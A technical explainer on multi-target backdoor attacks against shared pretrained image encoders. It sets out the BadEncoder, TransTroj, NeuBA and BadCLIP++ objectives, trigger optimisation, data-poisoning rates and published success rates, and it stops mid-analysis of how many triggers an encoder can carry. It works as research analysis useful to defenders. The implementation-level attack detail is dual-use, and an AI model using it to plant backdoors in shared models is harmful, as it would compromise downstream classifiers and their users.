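# Multi-target backdoors in a pretrained image encoder shared by several downstream tasks

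## Image encoders, the classifiers built on them, and what a backdoor does

An image encoder is a neural network that converts an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the image. Images with similar content get similar vectors. The encoder doesn't assign classes, so a developer who wants to sort traffic signs, or tell diseased tissue from healthy tissue, adds a small classifier that uses the vector to predict a class. Training a good encoder takes many images and a lot of computation, while training the classifier takes few images and little computation, so a few organisations train encoders and many others download them.

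A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in the encoder's weights. When an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the encoder produces a feature vector that leads a classifier to predict a class the attacker chose. The encoder processes all other images normally. Several classifiers often use the same encoder, which is then called a shared backbone, and an attacker can make it respond to several triggers, each meant for a different class or classifier. This is usually called a multi-target backdoor, though the literature uses that phrase for at least four different things.

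### Pretraining without class labels

Encoders of this kind learn from images that nobody has sorted into classes. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced one such method, SimCLR, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). Training takes a batch of N images and makes two altered copies of each, by random cropping and resizing, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns every copy into a feature vector, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns that into a second vector $z$. Two copies $i$ and $j$ of the same image then incur the loss

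$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), the sum runs over the other 2N − 1 copies in the batch, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss favours close matches. The loss falls when the two copies move together and when copies of other images move away. The choice of alterations matters a good deal: two crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, so without colour distortion the network can pair them by colour alone and learn little else. After training, the developer throws the projection head away and keeps the encoder.

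CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) uses captions in place of altered copies. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes training it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, whose outputs have the same length, so one can compare an image directly with a sentence. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each true caption was compared with 32,767 wrong ones.

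Neither procedure includes a list of classes for a later task. An attacker who tampers with a SimCLR encoder therefore has no "truck" label to reassign and has to manipulate feature vectors instead.

### Building a classifier on top

A customer runs labelled images through the encoder and trains a head, the small part that maps a feature vector to a class. A single linear layer can be enough. Chen and colleagues reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear layer on SimCLR's features, matching a ResNet-50 trained entirely with labels. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), which introduced backdoor attacks on encoders of this type, used a head with two hidden layers.

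With CLIP, the customer can also build a zero-shot classifier, which needs no labelled images. The customer writes a sentence for each class, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The classifier assigns an image to the class whose sentence vector is closest to the image's feature vector. In effect, the text encoder supplies the weights of a linear head. Accuracy depends heavily on the task. Radford and colleagues report 76.2% on ImageNet. Jia and colleagues measured 29.83% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and only 11.73% on SVHN, which contains house-number digits from Google Street View.

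Frozen use means training only the head and leaving the encoder's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the encoder and the head together on the customer's data. Because this changes the weights that contain the backdoor, a result from frozen use can't be assumed to hold for a fine-tuned copy. Interpreting a published success rate therefore requires knowing which method the experiment used.

Freezing an encoder makes it attractive to share. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) reports state-of-the-art object detection and image segmentation from a single frozen backbone with up to 7 billion parameters. Meta, which developed the model, notes that several applications can use the same forward pass and so share the computation. They also share any flaws in the backbone. If five heads take the same vector as input, a trigger that moves the vector changes the input to all five, although perhaps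 only one has a class in the region where the vector lands.

### The attacker's position and materials

Jia and colleagues describe two possible attackers. One is a dishonest provider who puts a backdoor into its own encoder before sharing it. The other is a third party who adds a backdoor to a copy of someone else's clean encoder and republishes it, for instance on GitHub. Neither attacker has any control after the customer downloads the file, and neither sees the downstream data or interferes with how the head is trained.

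Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, assume much the same for model hubs such as Hugging Face, and mention that hijacked web addresses could direct people to the backdoored copy. Their customer fine-tunes the whole model, which makes the attack harder. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, also assume an attacker who controls pretraining and releases a backdoored encoder to users who can inspect neither the data nor the procedure. As Jia and colleagues state, the attack depends on the customer taking the encoder from an untrusted source.

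For each backdoor, the attacker picks a trigger, a downstream task and a target class, which is the class the attacker wants triggered images to receive in that task. Together, these three make up a trigger–target pair. In most of Jia and colleagues' experiments, the trigger is a white square of 10 × 10 pixels in the bottom right corner of a 32 × 32 image. It covers nearly a tenth of the image and is easy to see. Wang and colleagues instead compute a faint change to every pixel, shifting its values by at most 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

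The encoder has no classes, so the attacker represents the target class with a reference image, such as a picture of a stop sign from the internet. The attacker also needs shadow images, which are unlabelled images of any sort (Jia and colleagues used 50,000 by default). The attacker adds the trigger to these and retrains the encoder until their feature vectors match that of the reference image, while keeping the vectors of clean images roughly unchanged. A head that classifies the reference image as "stop sign" will then tend to classify triggered images the same way. If the head misclassifies the reference image, the attack misses its target class too.

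*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) separates encoder-level attacks, in which the attacker trains the encoder with a loss of their own design, from data-level attacks, in which a weaker attacker only leaves images containing the trigger on the internet for a provider to collect. It cites Carlini and Terzis, who found that poisoning 0.01% of the pretraining data was enough for a data-level attack. The multi-target attacks on encoders by Jia and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues are both encoder-level attacks.

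Poisoned pretraining data can also do harm without a trigger. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) describes an attack in which the attacker chooses particular clean images in advance, such as one photograph of a stop sign, and the downstream classifiers misclassify those images even though they are unmodified. The attack can affect several tasks at once, but the attacker cannot activate it on a new image, and a search for triggers would not be expected to find it.

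### Accuracy, attack success and the baseline

Nearly every paper on the subject reports three numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched images that a classifier built on the clean encoder labels correctly. Backdoored accuracy is the same measurement for a classifier built on the backdoored encoder. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that a classifier assigns to their trigger's target class.

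As a made-up example, a task has ten classes, 1,000 test images (100 per class) and "truck" as the target class. The classifier built on the clean encoder labels 760 images correctly, so clean accuracy is 76%. The classifier built on the backdoored encoder labels 755 correctly, so backdoored accuracy is 75.5%. When the trigger is added to all 1,000 images, the backdoored classifier labels 980 of them "truck", an attack success rate of 98%. The clean classifier labels 110 of the same triggered images "truck". This 11% is the baseline, the success rate an attacker would get without modifying the encoder.

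With a baseline of 11% the correction hardly matters. It matters a great deal in some published experiments. Jia and colleagues pretrained an encoder on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and measured the following for three downstream tasks, one backdoor at a time (STL10 is another set of photographs in ten classes):

| Downstream task | Target class | Baseline on clean encoder | Attack success rate |
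|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | priority sign | 2.79% | 98.64% |
| STL10 | truck | 10.38% | 99.73% |
| SVHN | digit one | 37.53% | 99.14% |

The attack clearly works in all three rows, but a weaker attack that scored 40% would be a partial success on GTSRB and almost no success on SVHN. Jia and colleagues attribute the SVHN figure to the dataset's class imbalance, with "one" being the most common digit. The classifier's weakness probably contributes too, since it classifies only 58.50% of clean images correctly and may well default to the most common digit when its prediction is uncertain.

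Class frequency cannot fully explain the baseline. With zero-shot CLIP on SVHN, the baseline rose to 53.55% for the target "zero", even though a zero-shot classifier has seen no training labels from which to learn class frequencies. The classifier was bad at the task and favoured one answer. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a paper on detection, still uses the SVHN set-up, testing against BadEncoder with CIFAR-10 pretraining, an SVHN classifier and label 1 as the target.

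Papers also differ in which images they count. Jia and colleagues add the trigger to every test image, including those that already belong to the target class, so in the made-up example a trigger with no effect could still score about 10%. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) counts an attempt only when the target differs from the image's true class. The two conventions give almost the same figure when success rates are near 100%, but different figures for weak attacks.

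Comparing clean and backdoored accuracy is a poor way to detect a backdoor. In most of Jia and colleagues' tests the two were within one percentage point of each other, and on SVHN the backdoored encoder did better by about ten points (69.32% against 58.50% when SVHN was also the target). They suspect that the additional training happened to improve the features for a noisy dataset. A customer who has only the downloaded copy also cannot compute clean accuracy or the baseline, because both require a clean encoder.

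### Four meanings of "multi-target"

Papers that advertise a multi-target attack may have shown quite different things.

An attacker can target several classes in one task by giving each class its own trigger, and one classifier responds to all of them. Jia and colleagues did this on STL10, using white, green and purple squares in different positions to target "airplane", "truck" and "horse", respectively. Each trigger had a success rate above 99%. Separate success rates don't measure the confusion rate, which is how often one trigger produces another's target class.

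A backdoored encoder can target a different class in each of several tasks, with one trigger for the traffic-sign classifier, another for the digit classifier, and so on. Jia and colleagues tested this on three tasks. Wang and colleagues tested it on five, with target classes ranging from "leopard" in CIFAR-100 to "Samoyed" in a set of pet photographs, and stress that they trained a single backdoored model and then fine-tuned it five times. This is the most direct threat to anyone who runs a shared encoder, because the teams behind the separate classifiers may never share their findings with each other.

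Wang and colleagues also tested "sunflower", a class shared by CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256, and found that one trigger worked in all three, with success rates of 100%, 98.68% and 98.79%. The definition above counts this as three trigger–target pairs because the tasks differ, but the encoder contains only one association, between the trigger and the region where sunflowers lie. The result is therefore good evidence that a backdoor works across tasks, but no evidence that an encoder can hold several backdoors.

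Doan and colleagues train a second network that generates a trigger for any class the attacker chooses. Given an image $x$ and a desired class $c$, it adds a faint pattern $g(c, x)$, and the classifier is trained to output $c$ whatever the image shows. They demonstrated this on ordinary classifiers for four datasets, with the attacker training the classifier itself on labelled data. A supplier of encoders does not train the classification head and often does not know its classes, so these results cannot be assumed to hold for a shared encoder without a further experiment. *SFIBA* (2025) also aims to attack every class, using a trigger method specific to each, and uses the word "payload" for the number of classes that an attacker can target.

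*WaNet* (2021) uses "multi-target" for what others call an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger shifts each image to the next class in the list, and the last class wraps round to the first. Every class is a target, but the attacker can't choose the target for a given image because the image's own class determines it. A "multi-trigger" attack need not be multi-target. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024), several adversaries each plant a trigger, and in one variant all the triggers have the same target class.

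## How several trigger–target pairs are put into one encoder

BadEncoder uses the same objective whether the attacker targets three classes in one task or one class in each of three tasks. The formula includes only triggers, reference images and shadow images, with no terms for tasks, heads or class names. The attacker copies the clean encoder and fine-tunes the copy by gradient descent, using all the triggers at every step.

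### The BadEncoder objective

The clean encoder is $f$ and the backdoored one is $f'$. The attacker has $t$ trigger–target pairs, and pair $i$ consists of a trigger $e_i$ and $r_i$ reference images $x_{i1}, \ldots, x_{ir_i}$. The set of shadow images is $D_s$, $x \oplus e_i$ is image $x$ with trigger $e_i$ added, and $s$ is cosine similarity. Jia and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of three terms.

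The matching term brings triggered images and reference images together:

$$L_0 = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{j=1}^{r_i}\sum_{x \in D_s} s\big(f'(x \oplus e_i),\, f'(x_{ij})\big)}{|D_s| \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i}$$

This term averages the similarity between every triggered shadow image and every reference image of the same pair. Because of the minus sign, it falls as similarity rises, and a perfect match gives −1.

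A perfect match doesn't determine where the vectors meet. The backdoored encoder produces both of them, so training could move the reference image towards the triggered images, and a head might then misclassify both. The reference term prevents this by keeping each reference image where the clean encoder put it:

$$L_1 = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{j=1}^{r_i} s\big(f'(x_{ij}),\, f(x_{ij})\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i}$$

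The clean-image term does the same for shadow images without a trigger:

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

This preserves the accuracy of classifiers built on the encoder. Zero-shot classifiers especially depend on it because the attack does not change CLIP's text encoder. If the image vectors drifted, they would no longer line up with the sentence vectors, and zero-shot classifiers have no trained head to correct for the drift.

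The full objective is $L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, both 1 by default, weight the reference and clean-image terms. No term compares the triggered images of one pair with the reference images of another, so the objective doesn't directly penalise a trigger for producing the wrong target.

### Two pairs in two dimensions

A made-up example shows what training has to achieve. Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers per image. The attacker wants one trigger to produce "stop sign" in a traffic-sign task and another to produce "seven" in a digit task. The clean encoder maps the stop-sign reference image to (1, 0) and the seven reference image to (0, 1). It maps two shadow images, a dog and a ship, to (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8).

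Before training, the triggers have no effect, so a dog with a trigger is still at (−0.8, 0.6). The four similarities in the matching term are −0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and −0.8, which gives $L_0 = 0.1$. The other two terms are already at −1 because nothing has moved, and the total is −1.9. After ideal training, the backdoored encoder would produce these vectors:

| Shadow image | No trigger | Stop-sign trigger | Seven trigger |
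|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (−0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ship | (0.6, −0.8) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The two reference images stay where they were, and the total reaches its minimum of −3. This requires the encoder to ignore the photograph's content whenever a trigger is present and to distinguish between the two triggers.

Now suppose training produces an encoder that detects whether there is a trigger but not which one. Its loss is lowest when it maps all triggered images to (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the references. The similarity to each reference is then 0.71 and the total is −2.71. The loss has fallen by about three quarters of the possible amount, yet both triggers have the same effect.

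Similar targets make the problem worse. If the two reference vectors were only 20 degrees apart, the vector halfway between them would be 10 degrees from each, with a cosine similarity of 0.985 and a loss only 0.015 above the minimum. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the triggers remain separate in the encoder, and checking a multi-target claim also requires the confusion rate. Jia and colleagues' three STL10 targets (airplane, truck and horse) are probably easier to keep apart than a truck and a car, which are also both STL10 classes.

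A real encoder outputs hundreds of numbers, which leaves much more room for separate targets. The attacker still can't choose how far apart the classes lie, because the clean encoder has already determined that.

### What happens when a term is missing

Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn from an attack with a single target, "truck" in STL10. Clean accuracy was 76.14%, and the baseline success rate on the clean encoder was 10.38%.

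| Term removed | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Matching term ($L_0$) | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Reference term ($L_1$) | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| Clean-image term ($L_2$) | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Without the matching term, nothing connects the trigger to the truck. Training only keeps the encoder as it was, so the success rate is close to the baseline.

Without the reference term, the vectors for the triggered images and the reference image can move together to a point where the head misclassifies them. Jia and colleagues added the term to prevent this. Misclassification of the reference image doesn't fully explain a figure as high as 59.15%, because it should have made the attack fail almost completely. The vectors may have ended up near the edge of the truck region, with some triggered images on either side, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

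Without the clean-image term (last row), the attack success rate fell to 9.09%. This is surprising because the term protects accuracy, and one might expect the attack to get easier without it. Jia and colleagues found that the downstream classifier had become less accurate and in particular misclassified the reference image.

The formulas suggest how this happens. With one pair and no clean-image term, an encoder that gives the reference vector for every image, triggered or not, scores a perfect −1 on both remaining terms. The 50% accuracy is well above chance for ten classes, so training didn't go that far, but nothing stopped the vectors of ordinary images from drifting. The customer then trains the head on the drifted vectors. The reference image is still at its old position, but other trucks may no longer be near it, so this type of backdoor works only if the encoder still encodes ordinary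 images well.

With two or more pairs, a constant output no longer minimises the remaining terms, because different reference images have different vectors. The vectors of clean images could still drift, so the term that prevents this should still be necessary, but Jia and colleagues report the ablation for only one target.

The choice of reference image can matter as much as a missing term. Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks from the internet separately, and the attack succeeded 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23% of the time. The head misclassified the two pictures with low success rates. Using all three together gave a success rate of 99.24%, so an attacker who can't see the downstream data has a reason to collect several reference images for each target.

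### How the weights change as pairs are added

What follows is a deduction from the formulas, not a result that Jia and colleagues report. Suppose every pair has the same number of reference images. Let $L_0^{(i)}$ and $L_1^{(i)}$ be the matching and reference terms computed for pair $i$ alone. The objective then becomes

$$L = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(L_0^{(i)} + \lambda_1 L_1^{(i)}\right) + \lambda_2 L_2$$

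Each pair gets $1/t$ of the weight, while the clean-image term keeps all of its own. With ten pairs and the default settings, each pair's matching term has a weight of 0.1 and the clean-image term a weight of 1. Multiplying the whole expression by $t$ doesn't change where its minimum lies, and gives

$$tL = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(L_0^{(i)} + \lambda_1 L_1^{(i)}\right) + t\lambda_2 L_2$$

For any one pair, adding others thus has the same effect on the balance as raising $\lambda_2$ to $t\lambda_2$ in a single-target attack. When Jia and colleagues varied $\lambda_2$ with one target, the success rate began to fall once $\lambda_2$ exceeded about 1. The success rate stayed stable with $\lambda_1$ as high as 10. Extra pairs therefore shift the balance in the direction that weakened the single-target attack.

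They attribute the difference to the shadow set being much larger than the set of reference images. Size alone can't be the reason, because each term is averaged over its images. More likely, the clean-image term constrains the encoder on thousands of different images, while the reference term constrains it on just one.

The $1/t$ factor may matter little, because the weights affect the best solution only when the terms conflict. An encoder that could produce every vector in the table above would minimise all three terms at once under any weights, and the smaller share per pair would at most slow training. In Jia and colleagues' tests with three pairs, every trigger succeeded more than 93% of the time. The attacker can also change the weights, so a falling success rate at large $t$ could result from this formula's default weighting rather than from a lack of capacity in the encoder.

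Pair $i$ gets $r_i / \sum_k r_k$ of the weight, where $r_i$ is its number of reference images. If there are only two pairs, one with three reference images and the other with one, their shares are 75% and 25%. An attacker who adds reference images to make success on a difficult target more likely reduces the weight on the other targets, so a published comparison between targets should state how many reference images each one had.

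Computation also grows with the number of pairs. For $t$ pairs and a batch of $b$ shadow images, the backdoored encoder processes $b$ clean images and $tb$ triggered ones, plus a few reference images. That is about $2b$ images with one pair and $11b$ with ten, which is 5.5 times as many. With a thousand pairs, one for each class in ImageNet, it would be about 500 times as many. The extra computation doesn't prevent an attacker from implanting a handful of backdoors, but it makes extending the method directly to every class of a large dataset computationally demanding.

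### A later attack that keeps the sum but has one trigger

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the visible square with a faint change that a second network adds to each image. The attack, INACTIVE, alternates between training this network and training the encoder. Much of its objective, including the sum over $t$ pairs, comes from BadEncoder. The paper describes a separate trigger for each pair.

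INACTIVE's objective sums over the pairs, but its formulas write a triggered image as $x'$, with no index for the pair, and its algorithm trains a single trigger network. Taken literally, the sum makes one triggered image match the reference images of every pair at once. In the two-dimensional example, this would give the halfway vector (0.71, 0.71), making the triggers indistinguishable. The problem doesn't arise in the reported experiments, which attack one downstream dataset at a time. A working multi-target version would need a separate trigger network for each pair, or one that takes the desired target as an input, as in Doan and colleagues' attack on ordinary classifiers. The sum is therefore not evidence that INACTIVE can handle several targets.

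The work on INACTIVE is more useful for its finding that a trigger is hard to implant if it resembles the alterations, such as changes of colour, that contrastive pretraining teaches an encoder to ignore. When Zhang and colleagues used BadEncoder's method with the trigger from WaNet, a slight warping of the image, the success rate averaged 10.93% over six combinations of datasets. INACTIVE's own trigger, which they optimised to differ from the pretraining alterations, averaged 99.09%. Removing the loss term for that difference lowered success on one task from 99.58% to 67.84%.

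Zhang and colleagues also prove that an attacker cannot use a pretraining alteration as a trigger if the encoder ignores it perfectly. The proof assumes that the encoder continues to ignore the alteration, but an attacker who retrains the weights may be able to change that, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

With several pairs, the encoder has to distinguish the triggers from one another as well as from ordinary alterations. Triggers that differ only in colour may be a poor choice for an encoder trained to ignore colour. Jia and colleagues' white, green and purple squares also differed in position, so it's unclear from their results whether the encoder distinguished them by colour, position or both.

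### Optimising the triggers before the encoder

In BadEncoder the trigger is arbitrary, and all the work of connecting it to the target happens in the encoder's weights. TransTroj, the attack by Wang and colleagues, divides the work into two stages. The attacker first collects reference images for each target (ten in their experiments) and averages their feature vectors under the clean encoder. Call this average $v_i$. The attacker then leaves the encoder unchanged and searches for a faint trigger that already moves images towards $v_i$:

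$$\min_{e_i}\; -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} s\big(f(x \oplus e_i),\, v_i\big) \quad \text{with every pixel change at most } \xi$$

In the second stage, the triggers are fixed and the attacker trains the encoder to complete the match. The loss for one pair is

$$-\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} s\big(f'(x \oplus e_i),\, v_i\big) \;+\; \lambda L_2$$

where $L_2$ is the same clean-image term as before. Wang and colleagues print both second-stage terms without their minus signs, and minimising those versions would push the vectors apart. The stated aim of making them similar requires the signs shown here.

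There is no separate reference term because $v_i$ is a list of numbers that stays fixed during training. The clean-image term still has to keep the region around $v_i$ associated with the right class. Averaging also partly protects against a bad reference image. With a single picture of a dog as the reference, one attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 6.43% of the time, because the downstream model didn't recognise that picture as a dog.

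Wang and colleagues designed the first stage to help the backdoor survive fine-tuning. A white square never appears in the customer's data, so nothing in that data maintains its connection to the target. The encoder gives an optimised trigger vectors similar to those of the target class, so training on real examples of the class may help to preserve the connection. To test whether this stage was necessary, they replaced only the trigger, with "sunflower" as the target. After fine-tuning, the optimised trigger succeeded at least 98.68% of the time on three datasets. Success rates ranged from 6.29% to 68.84% for a patch and from 1.43% to 90.61% for a pattern of faint stripes. Tightening the limit on pixel changes from 10 to 3 also reduced success considerably, because the fainter trigger could not move the vectors close enough to the target.

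For several targets, the attacker optimises one trigger per target and then trains a single encoder on all of them. Wang and colleagues describe this in words but give no combined loss, so it is unclear how each pair is weighted and whether the $1/t$ argument applies. The pairs don't compete in the first stage, because each trigger is optimised separately on the unchanged clean encoder. They compete only in the second stage, when they share the encoder's weights, and by then each trigger has already moved its images part of the way towards its target.

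This may make dilution less of a problem. Wang and colleagues give the clean-image term ten times the weight of the matching term by default, and their attack still reaches five targets. The comparison with BadEncoder is rough because the encoders, triggers and data differ.

A drawback is that each faint trigger covers the entire image, so two triggers alter the same pixels, whereas two patches can occupy different corners. Searching for each trigger separately does nothing to keep them distinct. If the clean encoder maps two targets to nearby vectors, their triggers may produce similar vectors from the start.

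### Preset output vectors

BadEncoder and TransTroj need pictures of the target class, but NeuBA, an earlier attack that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, does not. The attacker chooses an output vector for each of several triggers in advance and trains the encoder to produce that vector when the trigger is present. When a customer later builds a classifier on the encoder, each vector falls in the region of some class, and the classifier assigns that class to images with the corresponding trigger.

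This way, the attacker doesn't have to guess what customers will use the encoder for. The attacker can also place the vectors far apart, which avoids the problem of similar targets in the example above. However, the attacker can't choose which class each trigger produces. They would have to find out by trying each trigger on the finished classifier after deployment, and the class could differ from one classifier to the next.

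This is a small obstacle with two classes. As Wang and colleagues explain, a few preset vectors can cover both the positive and the negative class, so the attacker can get either answer. With more classes, the preset vectors may miss some. When Wang and colleagues plotted NeuBA's preset vectors together with the feature vectors of CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18 encoder, none of the preset vectors fell among those of the dog images. The feature vectors of reference dog pictures from the internet did fall in the same region as those of CIFAR-10's dogs.

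The number of preset vectors is therefore an upper limit on the number of classes an attacker can reach in a task. Six triggers could lead to anywhere from one to six classes. Someone testing a suspect encoder should record which class each trigger produces in each classifier, because testing for one class chosen beforehand could miss a working backdoor.

### Poisoning the pretraining data

A data-level attacker cannot choose the loss, so the backdoor must come only from the data they add to the pretraining set. For a model such as CLIP, the attacker can add a trigger to an image and mention the target in its caption. Ordinary contrastive training then brings the triggered image and the caption together, so the caption serves the same purpose as the reference image in BadEncoder. The untouched pairs in the dataset keep the encoder accurate, so the loss doesn't need a separate term for clean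 images.

Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, use a small pattern resembling a QR code and insert a phrase about the target, such as a banana, into the existing caption. The mixed caption looks more natural than a replacement but is a weaker example of the target, so they select images for which the average text vector of the altered captions is close to that of the target. They also optimise the pattern on a frozen pretrained model before adding it to any image, much as Wang and colleagues do. They typically poison 1,500 of 500,000 image-text pairs (0.3%) and report a 99.99% success rate at that level.

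*BadCLIP++* covers two kinds of attacker, one who can only poison the data and one who also controls training. The second can add loss terms that keep the poisoned images close to their captions and the weights close to their original values, so results for this attacker don't show what poisoned data could do alone. Liang and colleagues formulate the method for one trigger and one target in both cases.

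Extending it to several targets would raise a weighting problem like the one in BadEncoder, although this too is a deduction. Each trigger's influence depends on how many poisoned pairs contain it. If ten triggers shared the 1,500 poisoned pairs, each would have 150. If each trigger kept its 1,500, the attacker would have to poison 3% of the dataset, which a provider would be more likely to notice. Liang and colleagues argue that at low poisoning rates the clean data dominates training and erodes the backdoor. If so, splitting the poisoned pairs would weaken each backdoor. However, Carlini and Terzis needed to poison only 0.01% of the data for a single target. If that rate were enough for every trigger, 0.3% would be enough for thirty.

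Without captions, the attacker can't name the target in words. Two attacks of this type, CTRL and BLTO, do considerably worse than INACTIVE in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. With CIFAR-10 as both the pretraining and the downstream dataset, CTRL's success rate ranged from 61.90% to 85.30% and BLTO's from 84.63% to 94.78%, depending on the pretraining method. Zhang and colleagues add that both attacks need the downstream images to resemble the pretraining images. This seriously limits them when one encoder supplies classifiers for traffic signs, house numbers and pets, because the attacker would need suitable images for each task in the same pretraining set.

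## How many targets one encoder can carry

The largest published multi-target attack on a shared image encoder appears to use five trigger–target pairs, and the largest on an encoder pretrained without labels appears to use three. Nearly all of these triggers succeeded more than 98% of the time. Neither experiment added pairs until the attack failed, so the limit is unknown. There is reason to expect a much higher limit, both from geometry and from ordinary classifiers, in which attackers have planted a thousand targets.

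### Experiments with three and five targets

Jia and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18, a small network that outputs 512 numbers per image, on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and ran two multi-target experiments on it. One experiment targeted three STL10 classes, and the other targeted one class in each of three tasks. The table compares each target's success in these experiments with its success when planted alone.

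| Experiment | Target | Success alone | Success with two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks | GTSRB, priority sign | 98.64% | 93.35% |
| Three tasks | SVHN, digit one | 99.14% | 100.00% |
| Three tasks | STL10, truck | 99.73% | 100.00% |
| Three classes | STL10, truck | 99.73% | 100.00% |
| Three classes | STL10, airplane | not reported | 99.73% |
| Three classes | STL10, horse | not reported | 99.86% |

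Only the attack on the traffic sign target was less successful when the encoder carried several targets. Failures rose from about 170 to about 840 of GTSRB's 12,600 test images. Competition between the pairs could explain this, but GTSRB also had the least margin in trigger size. In single-target tests it needed a trigger of 10 × 10 pixels, the size of every trigger in the table, while 5 × 5 pixels were enough for STL10 and 3 × 3 for SVHN.

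A change of five percentage points can have other causes. When Jia and colleagues trained the STL10 head with a learning rate ten times higher, the attack success rate for a single truck target fell from 99.73% to 93.96%. They report one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so the GTSRB result is at most a hint of competition. The small gains for trucks are no stronger evidence, because the trigger's colour and position changed between the experiments.

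The extra targets reduced accuracy very little, if at all. With three STL10 classes as targets, accuracy on STL10 was 75.61%, against 76.14% for the clean encoder, a difference of about 42 images out of 8,000. When three tasks were attacked, accuracy rose from 81.84% to 82.98% on GTSRB and from 58.50% to 69.74% on SVHN, and fell from 76.14% to 75.75% on STL10. The large gain on SVHN also appeared in the single-target attacks, so the number of targets does not explain it.

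Wang and colleagues planted five targets, one in each of five tasks. Three of these targets can be compared with a single-target result for the same class.

| Task | Target | Success alone | Success among five | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy (five targets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | leopard | 100.00% | 99.89% | 80.11% | 79.75% |
| GTSRB | yield sign | no matching test | 99.98% | 98.54% | 98.80% |
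| Caltech 101 | sunflower | 98.68% | 98.21% | 96.14% | 95.45% |
| Caltech 256 | dog | no matching test | 99.27% | 82.03% | 81.04% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Samoyed | 99.73% | 99.51% | 88.09% | 87.79% |

All three matched targets did slightly worse in the encoder with five targets, but each difference amounts to only eight to eleven test images. That encoder's accuracy was also slightly lower on Caltech 101 (95.45%, against 95.68% to 95.85% for three single-target encoders) and Caltech 256 (81.04%, against 81.27% to 81.32%). On CIFAR-100 its accuracy was within the single-target range. If each added target reduces performance, five are too few to measure the effect reliably.

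This experiment is weaker evidence about self-supervised encoders for two reasons. The ResNet-18 was pretrained with labels on ImageNet, whose classes include leopards and Samoyeds, so it had already learned to separate some of the targets. Wang and colleagues also don't report how well their triggers work on the clean encoder. Because they optimise the triggers before changing any weights, some of the success may come from the triggers alone rather than from the changes to the encoder.

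Besides "sunflower", Wang and colleagues tried "leopard" and "kangaroo", which are also classes in CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256. Attack success rates ranged from 97.24% to 100% across the nine combinations of class and dataset, but each encoder again contained only one trigger.

### What such small numbers can establish

Five targets worked, so the limit is at least five for that encoder, those triggers and those classes. This establishes the threat, because an attacker who wants to compromise both a traffic-sign classifier and a digit classifier needs only two targets. It doesn't show that an encoder can hold a backdoor for every class of every task built on it.

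The choice of targets and triggers probably made the experiments easier. Jia and colleagues' three STL10 targets were much less alike than some of the 43 signs in GTSRB, where several speed limits differ only in the number inside a red circle. Their three triggers also occupied separate parts of the image. A 32 × 32 image has room for nine non-overlapping squares of 10 × 10 pixels, so a tenth trigger of that size would have to overlap another and differ from it in colour or pattern.

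Jia and colleagues also used favourable shadow images in both multi-target experiments, taking them from the encoder's own pretraining set, which a third party who modifies someone else's encoder may not have. With a single target and 10,000 shadow images, replacing CIFAR-10 images with food photographs lowered attack success on SVHN from 98.30% to 84.80%. They didn't repeat this test with several targets, so it's unknown whether poor shadow images lower success more when the encoder has more triggers to learn.

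No published experiment appears to increase the number of targets step by step beyond five on a self-supervised or CLIP encoder. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a multi-target attack on CLIP, although both attacked it successfully with single targets. A useful experiment would have to adjust BadEncoder's loss weights as the number of pairs grew. Otherwise, the dilution of those weights could be mistaken for a lack of capacity.

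### How many triggers a group of tasks needs

Suppose three classifiers share one encoder: a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, a digit classifier with 10 and a photograph classifier with 10. An attacker who gives each class in each task its own trigger, as in BadEncoder, needs 63 triggers.

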